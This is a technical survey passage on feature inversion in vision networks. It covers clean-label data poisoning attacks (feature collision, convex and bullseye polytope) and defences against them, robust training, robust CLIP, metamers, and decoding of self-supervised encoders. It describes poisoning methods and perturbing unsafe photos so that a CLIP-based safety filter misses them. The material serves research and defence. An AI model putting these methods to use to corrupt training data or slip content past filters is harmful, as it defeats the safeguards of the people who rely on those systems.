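Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built such images by feature inversion. The attacker picks a target image $x_t$, which the classifier should get wrong, and a base image $x_b$ from the class it should be mistaken for. The poison solves

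$$\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - x_b \rVert^2.$$

The search starts at the base image and alternates between two steps:

$$\hat x = x - \lambda \nabla_x \lVert f(x) - f(x_t) \rVert^2, \qquad x \leftarrow \frac{\hat x + \lambda\beta\, x_b}{1 + \lambda\beta}.$$

The first step moves the image's features closer to the target's. The second replaces the image with a weighted average of itself and the base. With $\lambda\beta = 0.25$, for example, the second step moves the image a fifth of the way back to the base.

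Shafahi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 photographs and the 2,048 features of InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet. They attacked 1,099 test photographs, one at a time, with a single poison each. Every attack succeeded, and the classifier's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. On average, the attacks rotated the classifier's decision boundary by 23 degrees but lowered its accuracy on other photographs by only 0.2 percentage points. The success rate was still 100% when no pixel value could differ from the base image by more than 2 out of 255.

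This was an easy case for the attacker because the classifier had more weights than training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally achievable.

Retraining the whole network makes the attack much harder because it changes the feature extractor the poison was designed for. In tests on a small version of AlexNet, a single poisoned image failed. Retraining adjusted the early layers until the image's features were back among those of its own class, and the final layer's decision boundary barely moved.

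To overcome this, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisons made from different base images and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. About 60% of attacks then made the network mistake a bird for a dog. The optimisation, the variety of base images and the blending were all necessary. The method relies less purely on matching features than the original, since the poisons now share some of the target's pixel content.

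### Surrounding the target

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's extractor has a similar problem, because a poison that matches the target on one network may not match it on another. In the two-feature example, suppose the poison's features are (3, 3) on the victim's network instead of (1, 3). The boundary becomes $3z_1 + z_2 = 6.5$, and the fish at (1, 3) is again classified as a fish.

A second poison at (0, 3) fixes this. The fish is now on the line between the two poisons, and any linear classifier that labels both of them "dog" must label it "dog" too. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, use the general version of this fact. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features,

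$$f(x_t) = \sum_j c_j f(x_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1.$$

A linear classifier's score for the target is then the same weighted average of its scores for the poisons, so if the poisons' scores are all positive, the target's score is too. If the target instead lies outside the region that the poisons enclose, some linear classifier separates it from all of them.

The *convex polytope* attack minimises the distance between the two sides of this equation on several substitute networks at once. It repeatedly finds the best weights $c_j$ for each network, takes one gradient step on the images, and clips the images so they stay near their base images. Each poison can be far from the target, so it shows fewer traces of the target than a poison that has to match it alone.

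Zhu and colleagues used 18 substitute networks and five poisoned pictures of ships to try to make a classifier mistake a given frog for a ship. They tested the poisoned pictures on eight other networks, two of which had architectures that none of the substitutes had. Matching the target directly never succeeded more than 50% of the time on any of the eight, while the polytope attack reached or came close to 50% on most.

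Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the search can stop once the target is just inside the enclosed region, where a small difference between networks can put it outside again. They fixed all the weights at $1/k$ for $k$ poisons, so the average of the poisons' features has to match the target vector. This puts the target at the centre and removes the slowest part of the calculation. Running 4,000 iterations took 47 minutes instead of 1,002, and the attack succeeded more often. When the substitute networks shared no training images with the victim's, however, both attacks worked only 20% to 25% of the time.

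### How often the attacks work

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reproduced the original experiments, then changed one detail at a time. With a more common training algorithm and random flips and crops of the training images, the success rate fell from 92% to 51% for feature collision (the Poison Frogs method) and from 88% to 19% for the convex polytope method. Some of the supposedly clean poisons were also badly distorted. One picture of a cat had become unrecognisable, which can happen because the original objective penalises changes to the base image but doesn't limit them.

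The success of these attacks also depends on the target image, which an average over random targets doesn't show. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained networks on clean data 100 times and recorded how reliably they recognised each test image throughout training. They then attacked a linear classifier on a frozen extractor, with poisons making up 1% of its training set. On the images that these networks recognised most reliably, which were the hardest to attack, feature collision succeeded 1.2% of the time and bullseye polytope 49.8%. On the images that were easiest to attack, the rates were 28.4% and 94.7%.

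### Choosing the features before the images

Lu and colleagues wanted to reduce a classifier's accuracy on all images, so they had no target photograph whose features they could copy. They first compute which features would reduce accuracy most, then search for images that have those features. The attacker knows the extractor, the training data and the training procedure.

1. *Choose bad weights.* Start from a trained linear classifier and change its weights by a limited amount in the direction that increases its error.
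2. *Compute poison features.* Training settles where the gradient of the loss is zero. The attacker therefore looks for feature vectors $\zeta$ whose gradient cancels that of the clean features at the bad weights $\hat\omega$:
$$\nabla_\omega \ell(f(\text{clean images}); \hat\omega) + \nabla_\omega \ell(\zeta; \hat\omega) = 0.$$
The search adjusts the entries of $\zeta$ directly, without any images.
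3. *Invert the features.* Find images that look normal and whose features are close to $\zeta$.

A classifier with two classes and two features shows how the cancelling works. For one training example, the gradient of the logistic loss is $(p - y)z$, where $z$ is the feature vector, $y$ is the label (0 or 1) and $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1. Suppose the bad weights are (2, 3) and the clean data's total gradient is (0.3, −0.2). A poison with label 1 and features (0.6, −0.4) has $p = 0.5$ and a gradient of (−0.3, 0.2), which cancels the clean gradient exactly. But a ReLU extractor can't output −0.4, and clipping the target to (0.6, 0) leaves a total gradient of about (0.16, −0.2), so training would move away from the bad weights.

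Lu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. For what they call fine-tuning, the extractor was a ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs without labels. For transfer learning, it was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Without poisons, accuracy was 89.71% for fine-tuning and 93.03% for transfer learning. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifier lost when the attacker added 1,500 poisons, or 3% of the training set.

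| Attack | Fine-tuning | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Poison features inserted directly, without images | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| One-stage search over pixels, unconstrained | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| One-stage search, images must look normal | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Three stages, with a decoder | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Three stages, with feature matching, $\beta = 0.25$ | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| The same, after removing abnormal images | – | 7.21 |

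The one-stage search adjusts the pixels until the gradients cancel, without computing poison features first. Without constraints, it produced images that looked like noise, with pixel values about 100 times larger than normal in fine-tuning and 290 times larger in transfer learning. Limiting pixel values to the normal range and penalising changes to the starting image removed most of the damage.

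Feature matching uses the alternating step from Poison Frogs, starting from the training image whose features are closest to the poison vector. In fine-tuning, it regained 3.8 of the 27 points lost to the constraint. In transfer learning, it caused a drop of 21.53 points, but most of that came from 181 of the 1,500 images, which had abnormally large pixel values that a simple check would catch. After Lu and colleagues removed those images, the drop was 7.21 points.

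Freezing the extractor can also protect a classifier. Lu and colleagues tested an older attack that slightly alters every training image. The attack cut accuracy by 74.84 points for a network trained from scratch, but by only 7.55 points for a linear classifier on a frozen extractor.

### Features without an acceptable image

In fine-tuning, inserting the poison features directly lowered the classifier's accuracy by 36.61 points, but using normal-looking images made to match those features lowered it by only 6.30 points. This is probably because no acceptable image has those features. Poison Frogs avoids this problem by taking its target vector from a real photograph.

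Lu and colleagues also report a squared distance of about 150 between the decoder's features and the poison features. This is weak evidence by itself, because they don't say how far apart the features of two ordinary photographs are. The decoder could also have missed a suitable image even if one existed. It had learned only from the features of real photographs, and it received intermediate features of the base image through extra connections. These connections made its pictures look normal but, as Lu and colleagues observed, largely determined the result.

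With feature matching, as Lu and colleagues weakened the penalty on changes to the base image, the accuracy drop in fine-tuning rose from 6.30 to 12.44 and then 14.37 points, but the noise in the images became obvious.

ReLU limits are probably not the main obstacle. Lu and colleagues repeated the transfer test with a vision transformer, whose final features can usually be negative. The poison features alone caused a drop of 46.51 points, while feature matching caused a drop of 6.33 points after abnormal images were removed.

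Lu and colleagues find it surprising that small changes to an image can move its features a long way, while a fairly small change in features can be so hard to produce with an image. Both can be true if the network amplifies changes in some directions and shrinks changes in others, as in the earlier two-pixel example with factors of 100 and 0.01. Matching a poison vector displaced along a shrunken direction would require a large change to the image.

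Some of the loss may have other causes. The search can fail to find a close match even when one exists, and feature matching gives each poison the label of its new base image, which may differ from the label used to compute the poison features. Running the same search with the features of real photographs at the same distance from the base would be a useful control. If the search matched those features well, the poison vectors themselves would be the likely problem.

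### Defences

Testing the classifier on trusted images reveals an attack that lowers overall accuracy but not a targeted one, so the owner has to find the poisons in the training set. A close feature match makes this easier, because a dog image with the features of a fish has mostly fish images around it in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) removes any training image whose label disagrees with the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours. It reports finding virtually all the poisons from two attacks while removing few clean images. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this method can fail if the poisons outnumber the images of the target's real class.

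Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared several defences on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and a frozen feature extractor. Without a defence, feature collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials and bullseye polytope in 95% to 100%. The table shows results for bullseye polytope with changes of up to 16 out of 255 per pixel value.

| Defence | Attack success | Images removed | Poisons among them |
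|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Deep k-NN | 0% | 363 | 176 |
| SAGE | 0% | 832 | 496 |
| EPIC | 15% | 9,237 | 481 |
| Meta-Sift | 35% | 1,000 | 84 |

EPIC removes images whose training gradients are isolated from the rest, and Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean. Deep k-NN stopped every attack in this setting, although it missed most of the poisons. With limits of 8 and 22, the attack succeeded against it 20% and 10% of the time. SAGE held the success rate to 0% at all three limits. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so a 0% result doesn't rule out a true rate of 10%, which would produce no successes about one time in eight.

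SAGE compares each training image with 22 images that an expert has already checked, two of which are known poisons. It removes the training image if the checked images' similarity-weighted vote is "poison". Finding the two known poisons may be the hard part, since Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. An attacker who knew about SAGE could also try to make the poisons less similar to one another.

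*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) seeks a provable guarantee that does not depend on recognising the poisons, for classifiers that learn from a few labelled examples. It assumes an attacker who knows the model and the data and can change both the image and the label of up to a fixed number of those examples. This covers feature collision and any other way of making the poisons within that limit.

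## Robust training and what a feature match proves, from 2019

Feature adversaries and poisoned images show that two images with different content can have closely matching features on an ordinary network. In 2019, researchers found that inversion gives very different results on a *robust model*, a network trained to give stable outputs under small, deliberately chosen changes to its input.

### Training against the worst small change

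Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ on labelled images as small as possible. Adversarial training, the usual way to make a robust model, instead solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximization finds the change $\delta$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that most increases the loss on the photograph $x$. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make the network predict the correct label $y$ despite that change. In practice, each training step first alters the pixels by a few steps of gradient ascent on the loss, then updates the weights using the altered image and its correct label.

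For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. If the score is $w \cdot x$ and should be positive, the worst change points opposite to $w$ and lowers the score by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert$. Suppose an object makes one pixel equal to 1 and another equal to 0.01. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 100) both give a score of 1, so both have the same loss in ordinary training. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst change lowers the first score to 0.9 and the second to −9. Adversarial training therefore favours patterns that are strong in the image over faint ones that the network has to amplify.

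### Inverting a robust network

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one. They trained both on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and fish. They set $\varepsilon$ to 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This is a change of about 2 out of 255 per value if spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image.

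The search started from one photograph and tried to match the feature vector of another, running for 10,000 steps without an image prior. The features came from the layer just before the class scores. On the ordinary network, the result often still looked like the starting photograph. On the robust network, it looked like the target, although the details differed, whether the search started from different photographs or from random noise.

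Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. On the ordinary network, the search got close to the target's features without moving far. On the robust network, it could not get close until the limit was far larger than the $\varepsilon$ used in training. Even under a tight limit, when the features matched poorly, the altered images showed some visible traits of the target.

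The robust network's reconstructions also resembled targets that were unlike its training images. These targets included structured random patterns and photographs from ImageNet classes that Restricted ImageNet leaves out. The features evidently describe more than which of the nine classes an image belongs to.

Mixtures of two feature vectors also worked as targets on the robustly trained network, although no photograph had produced them. As the proportions changed, the resulting images changed plausibly from one picture to the other, whereas averaging the pixels gave two faint, overlapping pictures. On the ordinary network, the results looked much like the averaged pixels, where the search had started.

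### Why nearby collisions disappear

Suppose a network's features never change by more than $K$ times the change in the image:

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le K \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Let $D$ be the feature distance between a source $x_s$ and a guide $x_g$. If an altered image $x$ has features within $r$ of the guide's, the triangle inequality gives

$$D \le \lVert f(x_s) - f(x) \rVert + \lVert f(x) - f(x_g) \rVert \le K \lVert x - x_s \rVert + r,$$

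so the image must have moved by at least $(D - r)/K$.

In the earlier two-pixel network, which multiplied the sum of the pixels by 100 and their difference by 0.01, $K$ is about 141 and $D$ is about 1. The bound is only 0.007, almost exactly the size of the change that fooled the network. Dividing the features by 100 would not help, because $D$ and $K$ would shrink by the same factor. A network resists nearby collisions only if its features change slowly and still keep different pictures well apart.

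When two images have the same features, $D$ is zero, so the bound does not limit how different the images can be. A network that outputs the sum of two pixels is very stable, but it gives the same output for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A network that gives the same output for every image is perfectly stable, but its output contains no information about the image. To rule out very different images with the same features, the features would also have to change by at least some fixed multiple of the change in the image, which adversarial training does not enforce.

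No ResNet-50 could meet that condition at this layer. The network maps 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 features, and a continuous function cannot be one-to-one when it maps to a space with fewer dimensions. The robust network must therefore also map some different images to exactly the same features. The experiment shows that gradient descent tends to find pre-images that resemble the target.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that on a robust network, images may need similar content to have similar features. They argue that local stability alone can't explain their result, since the search had to move much further than $\varepsilon$. However, local limits on how much the features can change add up along a path. If no change of size 3 could move the features more than a tenth of the way to the target, reaching it would take a total change of at least 30. Adversarial training enforces stability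 only around the training photographs, so it may be more surprising that the stability seems to hold between them too.

### Do robust features contain more of the image?

Robust training could improve inversion by making the features contain more recoverable detail, or by giving the search better gradients for recovering the same detail. A decoder can help separate these explanations because it can learn without the extractor's gradients.

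In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained identical decoders for ordinary and robust networks. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, decoders trained only on pixel error reached an average PSNR of 17.6 decibels on the ordinary network and 19.9 on the robust one. For a late layer of VGG-16, the figures were 18.4 and 21.1 decibels, which corresponds to almost halving the squared error. The VGG-16 decoders were also trained on a feature loss, which uses the extractor's gradients, so the AlexNet comparison is the cleaner test.

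The robust network was not better on every measure. When the AlexNet decoders were also trained with a discriminator, the ordinary network had a slightly better LPIPS score, 0.547 against 0.567 (lower is better).

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test by inverting only the 1,000 class scores. Their generator takes the scores and random noise and outputs a 64-by-64 image. A discriminator checks that the image looks natural and fits the scores. They trained one generator for an ordinary ResNet-152 and another for a robust one.

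Four people compared the two reconstructions of each of 64 photographs and chose the robust network's as closer to the original 76.5% of the time. The robust network's reconstructions were also closer by LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, at 0.314 versus 0.376. Both generators could invent plausible detail, but they had the same design and training photographs, so the difference probably came from the networks' scores.

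When the scores came from the robust network, drawing new noise for the generator also changed the image less, so those scores seem to have specified more of the picture. Neither set of scores reliably preserved the number of objects, their exact positions, or whether the picture was mirrored. The robust network gave better reconstructions of handwritten digits and clothing, although neither it nor the generator had trained on such pictures.

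These results are evidence against the idea that robust training only improves the gradients. They don't prove that ordinary features contain less information, because they show only how much detail a decoder can learn to extract. An ordinary network might store the same detail in differences too small for the decoder to detect. Zhang and colleagues' diffusion search showed how much of the detail in features a weaker method can miss.

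### Robust CLIP

CLIP's image encoder can be made robust by further training. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used two methods, each for two passes through ImageNet. One, called TeCoA, is adversarial training with the class names as text labels. The other, FARE, needs no labels and minimises

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert f_{\text{orig}}(x) - f(x + \delta) \rVert^2,$$

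where $f_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon = 4/255$. This penalises movement of the features directly, and it keeps them close to the originals, so the new encoder still works with CLIP's text encoder.

For inversion, Croce and colleagues minimised

$$\left\lVert \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert} - \frac{t}{\lVert t \rVert} \right\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(f(x), t),$$

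which ignores the length of the vectors. The search began with a mid-grey image plus faint noise of up to 8/255 and ran for 500 steps. The image had to stay within a distance of 100 from the starting point. That allows an average change (root mean square) of about 0.26 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 1, which is enough for ordinary contrast but excludes an image made entirely of pure black and white pixels. The limit therefore acts as a weak image prior.

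Inverting the original CLIP's features produced images that looked like noise. Inverting the robust versions' features, a vector of only 640 numbers, produced recognisable pictures with roughly the right subjects, colours and layout, and sometimes small text. Different random starts mostly gave slightly shifted or mirrored versions of the same scene.

Croce and colleagues also used other networks to measure how well each reconstruction matched its original. The table gives average cosine similarities for 100 photographs. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and the robust versions here come from FARE.

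| Image optimised on | Judged by CLIP | Judged by robust CLIP | Judged by DINO | Judged by robust DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Robust CLIP | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Robust DINO | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Images optimised on a network get a nearly perfect score from that network, whether they look like photographs or noise. Scores from the other networks are more informative, especially across the CLIP and DINO families, because each robust encoder started as a copy of the ordinary encoder in its own family. These scores still need a baseline, because the TeCoA version of CLIP gave 0.64 to the noise-like images optimised on ordinary CLIP.

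### Showing the matched images to people

A reconstruction shown beside its target can look more convincing than it is, because the reader knows what to look for. Feather and colleagues tested recognition without showing the target alongside. They use the term *model metamer* for an image whose features match those of a natural image at some layer. The term comes from colour vision, where metamers are different mixtures of light that people see as the same colour. Participants saw a metamer or a photograph for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, then chose one of 16 categories.

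The researchers made metamers of 400 photographs, starting each search from noise and running it for 24,000 steps without an image prior. When the matched layer ended in a ReLU, they treated the ReLU's slope as 1 everywhere during the search, so that inactive units still passed back a gradient.

People's ability to recognise metamers from ten ordinary networks, five of them trained on larger datasets, fell steadily with the depth of the layer, to near the 6.25% expected from guessing. Metamers from the earliest layers were usually as easy to recognise as photographs, mainly because they looked almost the same as the originals. In a laboratory version of the task, people recognised about 89% of ordinary photographs.

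A failed search can't explain this, because the features matched closely, often with correlations near 1, and small differences in the match did not predict which metamers people recognised.

Feather and colleagues then tried several changes to the networks and the search.

| Change | Recognition of metamers from deep layers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Clearly higher for all five networks, but still below photographs |
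| Training with random changes of the same size | No comparable gain |
| Smoothness penalty during the search, on an ordinary AlexNet | Higher, but lower than with adversarial training |
| Training on restyled images that discourage reliance on texture | No gain |
| Filtering before each reduction in resolution | Much higher at middle layers, little change at the last |

The choice of 16 categories makes even the robust results look better than they are, since people can often guess the category of a badly distorted image.

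More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised metamers far more often from the version that filtered the image before shrinking it.

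Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise deep metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50 but did better with those from robust networks. Much of what an ordinary network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network, and adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

If so, matching several networks at once should help, because an image would have to fit the features of all of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that this can produce natural-looking, recognisable images from late layers of convolutional networks, while images matched to the late layers of single networks remained unrecognisable.

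### Closer to human vision, or easier to search?

One interpretation of these results is that robust networks use features more like the ones people use. The other is that their features are no more human-like than those of standard networks, but gradient descent on them happens to find natural-looking images.

Human similarity judgements give some support to the first. Croce and colleagues used a dataset in which people chose which of two images was more like a third, a test that involves no search over images. A convolutional version of CLIP agreed with people 87.2% of the time before robust training, 90.6% after training with FARE, and 92.3% after training with TeCoA. But DINO improved only from 90.2% to 90.9%. On another test, in which people picked the odd one out of three objects, CLIP rose from 50.7% to 51.2% with FARE and fell to 48.1% with TeCoA.

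If robust networks do resemble human vision, they might resemble only part of it. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that they resemble peripheral vision.

There is also evidence that the search method affects the result. When Croce and colleagues optimised an image to match a text, ordinary CLIP mostly gave noise. When they optimised 32 randomly shifted, recoloured and partly masked copies of the image at once, ordinary CLIP also gave interpretable pictures, though robust CLIP's were still better. Ordinary CLIP must therefore respond to recognisable content, even if a plain search finds noise first.

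Both interpretations are probably partly right. Better gradients can't explain the results from the decoder trained only on pixel error, or the human similarity judgements. But robust features are still far from human ones, since people often fail to recognise images that closely match a robust network's features.

The evidence about ordinary networks is also firmer than the evidence about robust ones. One unrecognisable image with matching features is enough to prove that a match on an ordinary network does not guarantee shared content. Failing to find such an image for a robust network is much weaker evidence that a match does guarantee it, because another search method or starting point might find one.

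A feature match is also weaker evidence of shared content when someone has optimised the image to produce it. Croce and colleagues tested this with a filter that labels a picture as safe or unsafe according to the labelled picture with the most similar features. With ordinary CLIP, the filter correctly flagged 91.6% of unsafe photographs. They then altered those photographs to bring their features closer to those of 16 safe pictures, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. The filter flagged only 4.2% of the altered photographs, so a match was almost worthless as evidence of what they showed. With the FARE version of CLIP, the rate fell from 92.2% to 75.0%, so a match remained useful evidence, though an attacker could still fake it in many cases.

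### What robust training costs

Robust networks usually classify ordinary photographs less accurately than standard networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attacks differ between studies, so figures in the last column are comparable only within a study.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | Robust training | Robust training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Restricted ImageNet (Engstrom and colleagues) | 98.0 | 92.4 | 81.9 |
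| ResNet-50, ImageNet (Engstrom and colleagues) | 76.1 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| VGG-16, part of ImageNet (Rojas-Gomez and colleagues) | 65.0 | 48.7 | 23.0 |
| CLIP with FARE, ImageNet (Croce and colleagues) | 71.8 | 62.6 | 23.4 |
| CLIP with TeCoA, ImageNet (Croce and colleagues) | 71.8 | 67.1 | 35.3 |
| CLIP with FARE, 13 other datasets (Croce and colleagues) | 71.6 | 60.2 | 28.4 |
| CLIP with TeCoA, 13 other datasets (Croce and colleagues) | 71.6 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

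The ordinary networks scored below 5% under the same attacks, and most scored zero or close to it.

Robust training can also weaken privacy. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found that features from more robust encoders were easier to decode, and noted that this could be a security problem. A company that makes its extractor robust to stop feature adversaries may make it easier for someone with leaked features to recover the original photographs.

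## What inversion shows about self-supervised and transformer models, from 2020

From 2020, researchers also used inversion to compare pretrained networks. If several networks receive the same photographs, differences between the reconstructions may show what each kind of training makes a network keep or discard.

Such comparisons can easily confuse three claims: that the features contain information about a photograph, that a particular method can recover it, and that the network uses it to produce its output. A faithful reconstruction made from the features alone shows that they contain the information, unless the prior could have supplied it, but doesn't show that the network uses it. A poor reconstruction shows only that this method did not recover the information.

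### Colour in self-supervised ResNets

A self-supervised network learns from unlabelled photographs. In one common form of training, it receives two altered copies of a photograph, perhaps with different crops and shifted colours, and learns to give them similar features.

Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, compared 13 self-supervised networks with one trained on labels. All 14 were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They mostly measured how useful the networks' features were for other tasks, but they also inverted the features of images from 15 datasets, using Deep Image Prior, the untrained generator described earlier.

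Every network gave somewhat recognisable reconstructions. Those from the network trained with labels were closer to the originals by LPIPS and had much cleaner colours, especially in the red and blue channels. Ericsson and colleagues suggest that the colour shifts used in self-supervised training explain the difference in colour. Training a network to give a photograph and its recoloured copy the same features encourages it to ignore colour.

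This is plausible, but the networks also differed in their loss functions, length of training and extra components, so the study didn't isolate the effect of the colour shifts. The classification results also make it harder to conclude that the colour information is gone. With a linear classifier on top, the best self-supervised network identified flower species with 94.7% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for the network trained with labels. Colour ought to help identify flowers, although shape and texture may be enough.

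Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to give better reconstructions. The correlation between accuracy and error was −0.69 for LPIPS, −0.56 for the red channel, −0.22 for blue and −0.11 for green. With so few networks, the blue and green correlations are indistinguishable from zero.

### What the training objective changes

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compares two transformer encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Like CLIP, both learn to match pictures with their captions. SigLIP2 also learns to write captions, predict hidden parts of an image, and imitate the outputs of a copy of itself.

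The researchers trained decoders on 115,000 photographs to minimise squared pixel error. Each decoder received the encoder's final vector for every patch, scaled to length one. To score a reconstruction, they passed it and the original through CLIP or a larger SigLIP2 model and measured the cosine similarity between the two outputs.

SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher at all four image sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels, whichever model did the scoring. The largest p-value was 0.0002, so the difference is consistent, but with 1,000 images per test, even a small difference could produce a p-value that low.

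SigLIP2's added training tasks seem the most likely cause of the result, since two of them depend on details that a caption would leave out. The training data could also explain some of it, because SigLIP learned only from English captions and SigLIP2 learned from captions in many languages. The number of features can't explain it, because both encoders use 768 numbers to represent each patch of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values.

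Larger images also gave better scores. Each patch in a larger version of a photograph covers less of the scene, so its 768 numbers need to encode less of it. The scores may exaggerate the improvement because CLIP and SigLIP2 shrink a 512-pixel reconstruction to roughly half its width before comparing it, which hides fine errors.

Allakhverdov and colleagues then ranked other encoders, including five versions of CLIP, DINOv2, and SAM, a network that outlines objects. Encoders trained on image tasks did better than those trained only to match images with captions. But SAM received 1,024-pixel images and the CLIP models received 224-pixel ones, so the ranking doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of image size. The comparison between SigLIP and SigLIP2 is much better evidence of the effect of training.

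### Editing the features

Once researchers have a decoder, they can change the features and see how the picture changes. According to Allakhverdov and colleagues, Kazemi and colleagues inverted CLIP in 2024 to test whether it could combine concepts, and obtained pictures such as a "cat astronaut". Such a target has no original photograph for comparison, so researchers can only judge whether the picture looks right.

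Allakhverdov and colleagues chose an edit with a known answer, which was to swap the red and blue channels. They looked for a matrix $Q$ that turns the SigLIP2 features of a photograph into those of its colour-swapped copy, with the same matrix at every patch:

$$f^*_{k,l} = Q f_{k,l}, \qquad Q^\top Q = I, \qquad Q^2 = I.$$

The first condition on $Q$ means that it preserves lengths and angles. The second means that applying $Q$ twice restores the original features, just as swapping the channels twice restores the photograph.

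They fitted $Q$ on 1,024 photographs and tested it on others. Decoding the edited features gave almost the same picture as swapping the colours in the photograph, then encoding and decoding it. The decoder had no training on the swap, so the edit must rely on how the encoder represents colour.

The eigenvalues of $Q$ support this. If the features were the amounts of red, green and blue, swapping red and blue would leave (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) unchanged and reverse the sign of (1, 0, −1), so the eigenvalues would be 1, 1 and −1. When the researchers fitted a matrix without either condition, its eigenvalues still clustered near 1 and −1, so the conditions had not caused the pattern.

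A second experiment multiplied the blue channel by 0.9. The fitted matrix had eigenvalues equal to 1 or smaller than 1 in magnitude, as expected for an operation that shrinks some directions and leaves the rest unchanged. After twelve applications, the pictures looked nearly the same as photographs with no blue, although multiplying by 0.9 twelve times would leave 28% of it. Comparing pictures by eye is evidently not a precise test of the edit.

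The third edit turned the features of greyscale photographs into features of colour ones. It worked well for skin, grass, trees and sky, which have predictable colours. A greyscale photograph contains no colour information, so the matrix must have learned typical colours from the pairs used to fit it. The same matrix was applied separately to each patch, so the patch features must already distinguish grass from skin in a form that a linear map can use.

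### Recovering images from noisy features

Onoo and colleagues asked how far the features can move from their original values before inversion stops returning the photograph. They added Gaussian noise to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs and inverted the noisy features with Deep Image Prior for 10,000 steps.

They measured the strength of the noise by *correlation distance*, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and noisy features. For a feature vector $h$ whose entries have variance $\mathrm{Var}(h)$, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives a distance of about

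$$c \approx 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/\mathrm{Var}(h)}}.$$

They used ten distances between 0.1 and 0.99. A distance of 0.7 requires noise with a standard deviation 3.2 times that of the features.

In the early layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, features at a distance of 0.7 still gave reconstructions within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the original pixels. The early and middle layers of DINOv2 and the early layers of CLIP gave similar results.

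Onoo and colleagues summarise this tolerance as *representation size*. If $\pi(h)$ is the image that inversion returns for the feature vector $h$, the representation size of a photograph $x$ is

$$r_x = \max\{\, d(h, f(x)) \;:\; d(\pi(h), x) < 0.1 \,\},$$

where $d$ is correlation distance. It is the largest distance from the true features at which inversion still returns nearly the same picture. The definition includes the inversion method, so a network can have a small representation size because the search is poor.

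The table gives averages and standard deviations for five VGG19 layers and for the raw-pixel control described earlier. The last column is an estimate of what redundancy alone would produce.

| Target | Numbers per pixel value | Measured size | Size expected from redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1 | 0.32 ± 0.05 | – |
| conv1_1 | 21.3 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.80 |
| conv2_1 | 10.7 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.73 |
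| conv3_1 | 5.3 | 0.73 ± 0.09 | 0.63 |
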